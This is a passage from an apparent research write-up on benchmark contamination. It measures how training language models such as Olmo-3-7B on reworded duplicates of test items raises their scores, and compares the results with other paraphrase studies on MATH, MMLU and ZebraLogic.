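These results are from after ten epochs, so the models had seen reworded versions of each item about 40 times, not four. For Olmo-3-7B, part of the gap exists because the model trained without duplicates got worse during fine-tuning.

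The gains on items without duplicates are a problem for every method that separates leaked items from clean ones. The leakage ratio in this experiment is 50%, but scores also rose on the half without duplicates. Comparing the two halves would probably put the effect on Olmo-3-7B at about 5 points, although the items with duplicates gained 16.9.

Other experiments found no benefit when the wording differed between training and test. Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost their whole advantage when the MATH problems were reworded. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased MMLU questions, and the models scored no better than chance on the originals. But these models were weak. Wei and colleagues' clean 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same amount of text, scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Spiesberger and colleagues started with more capable models and trained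 them on step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, which probably made the underlying method easier to learn.

The effect also varies between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact copies raised Olmo 3's accuracy on the copied items by 11.5 points. Reworded versions hardly helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. It therefore makes sense to list reworded duplicates separately from exact ones, because the two can affect scores very differently.
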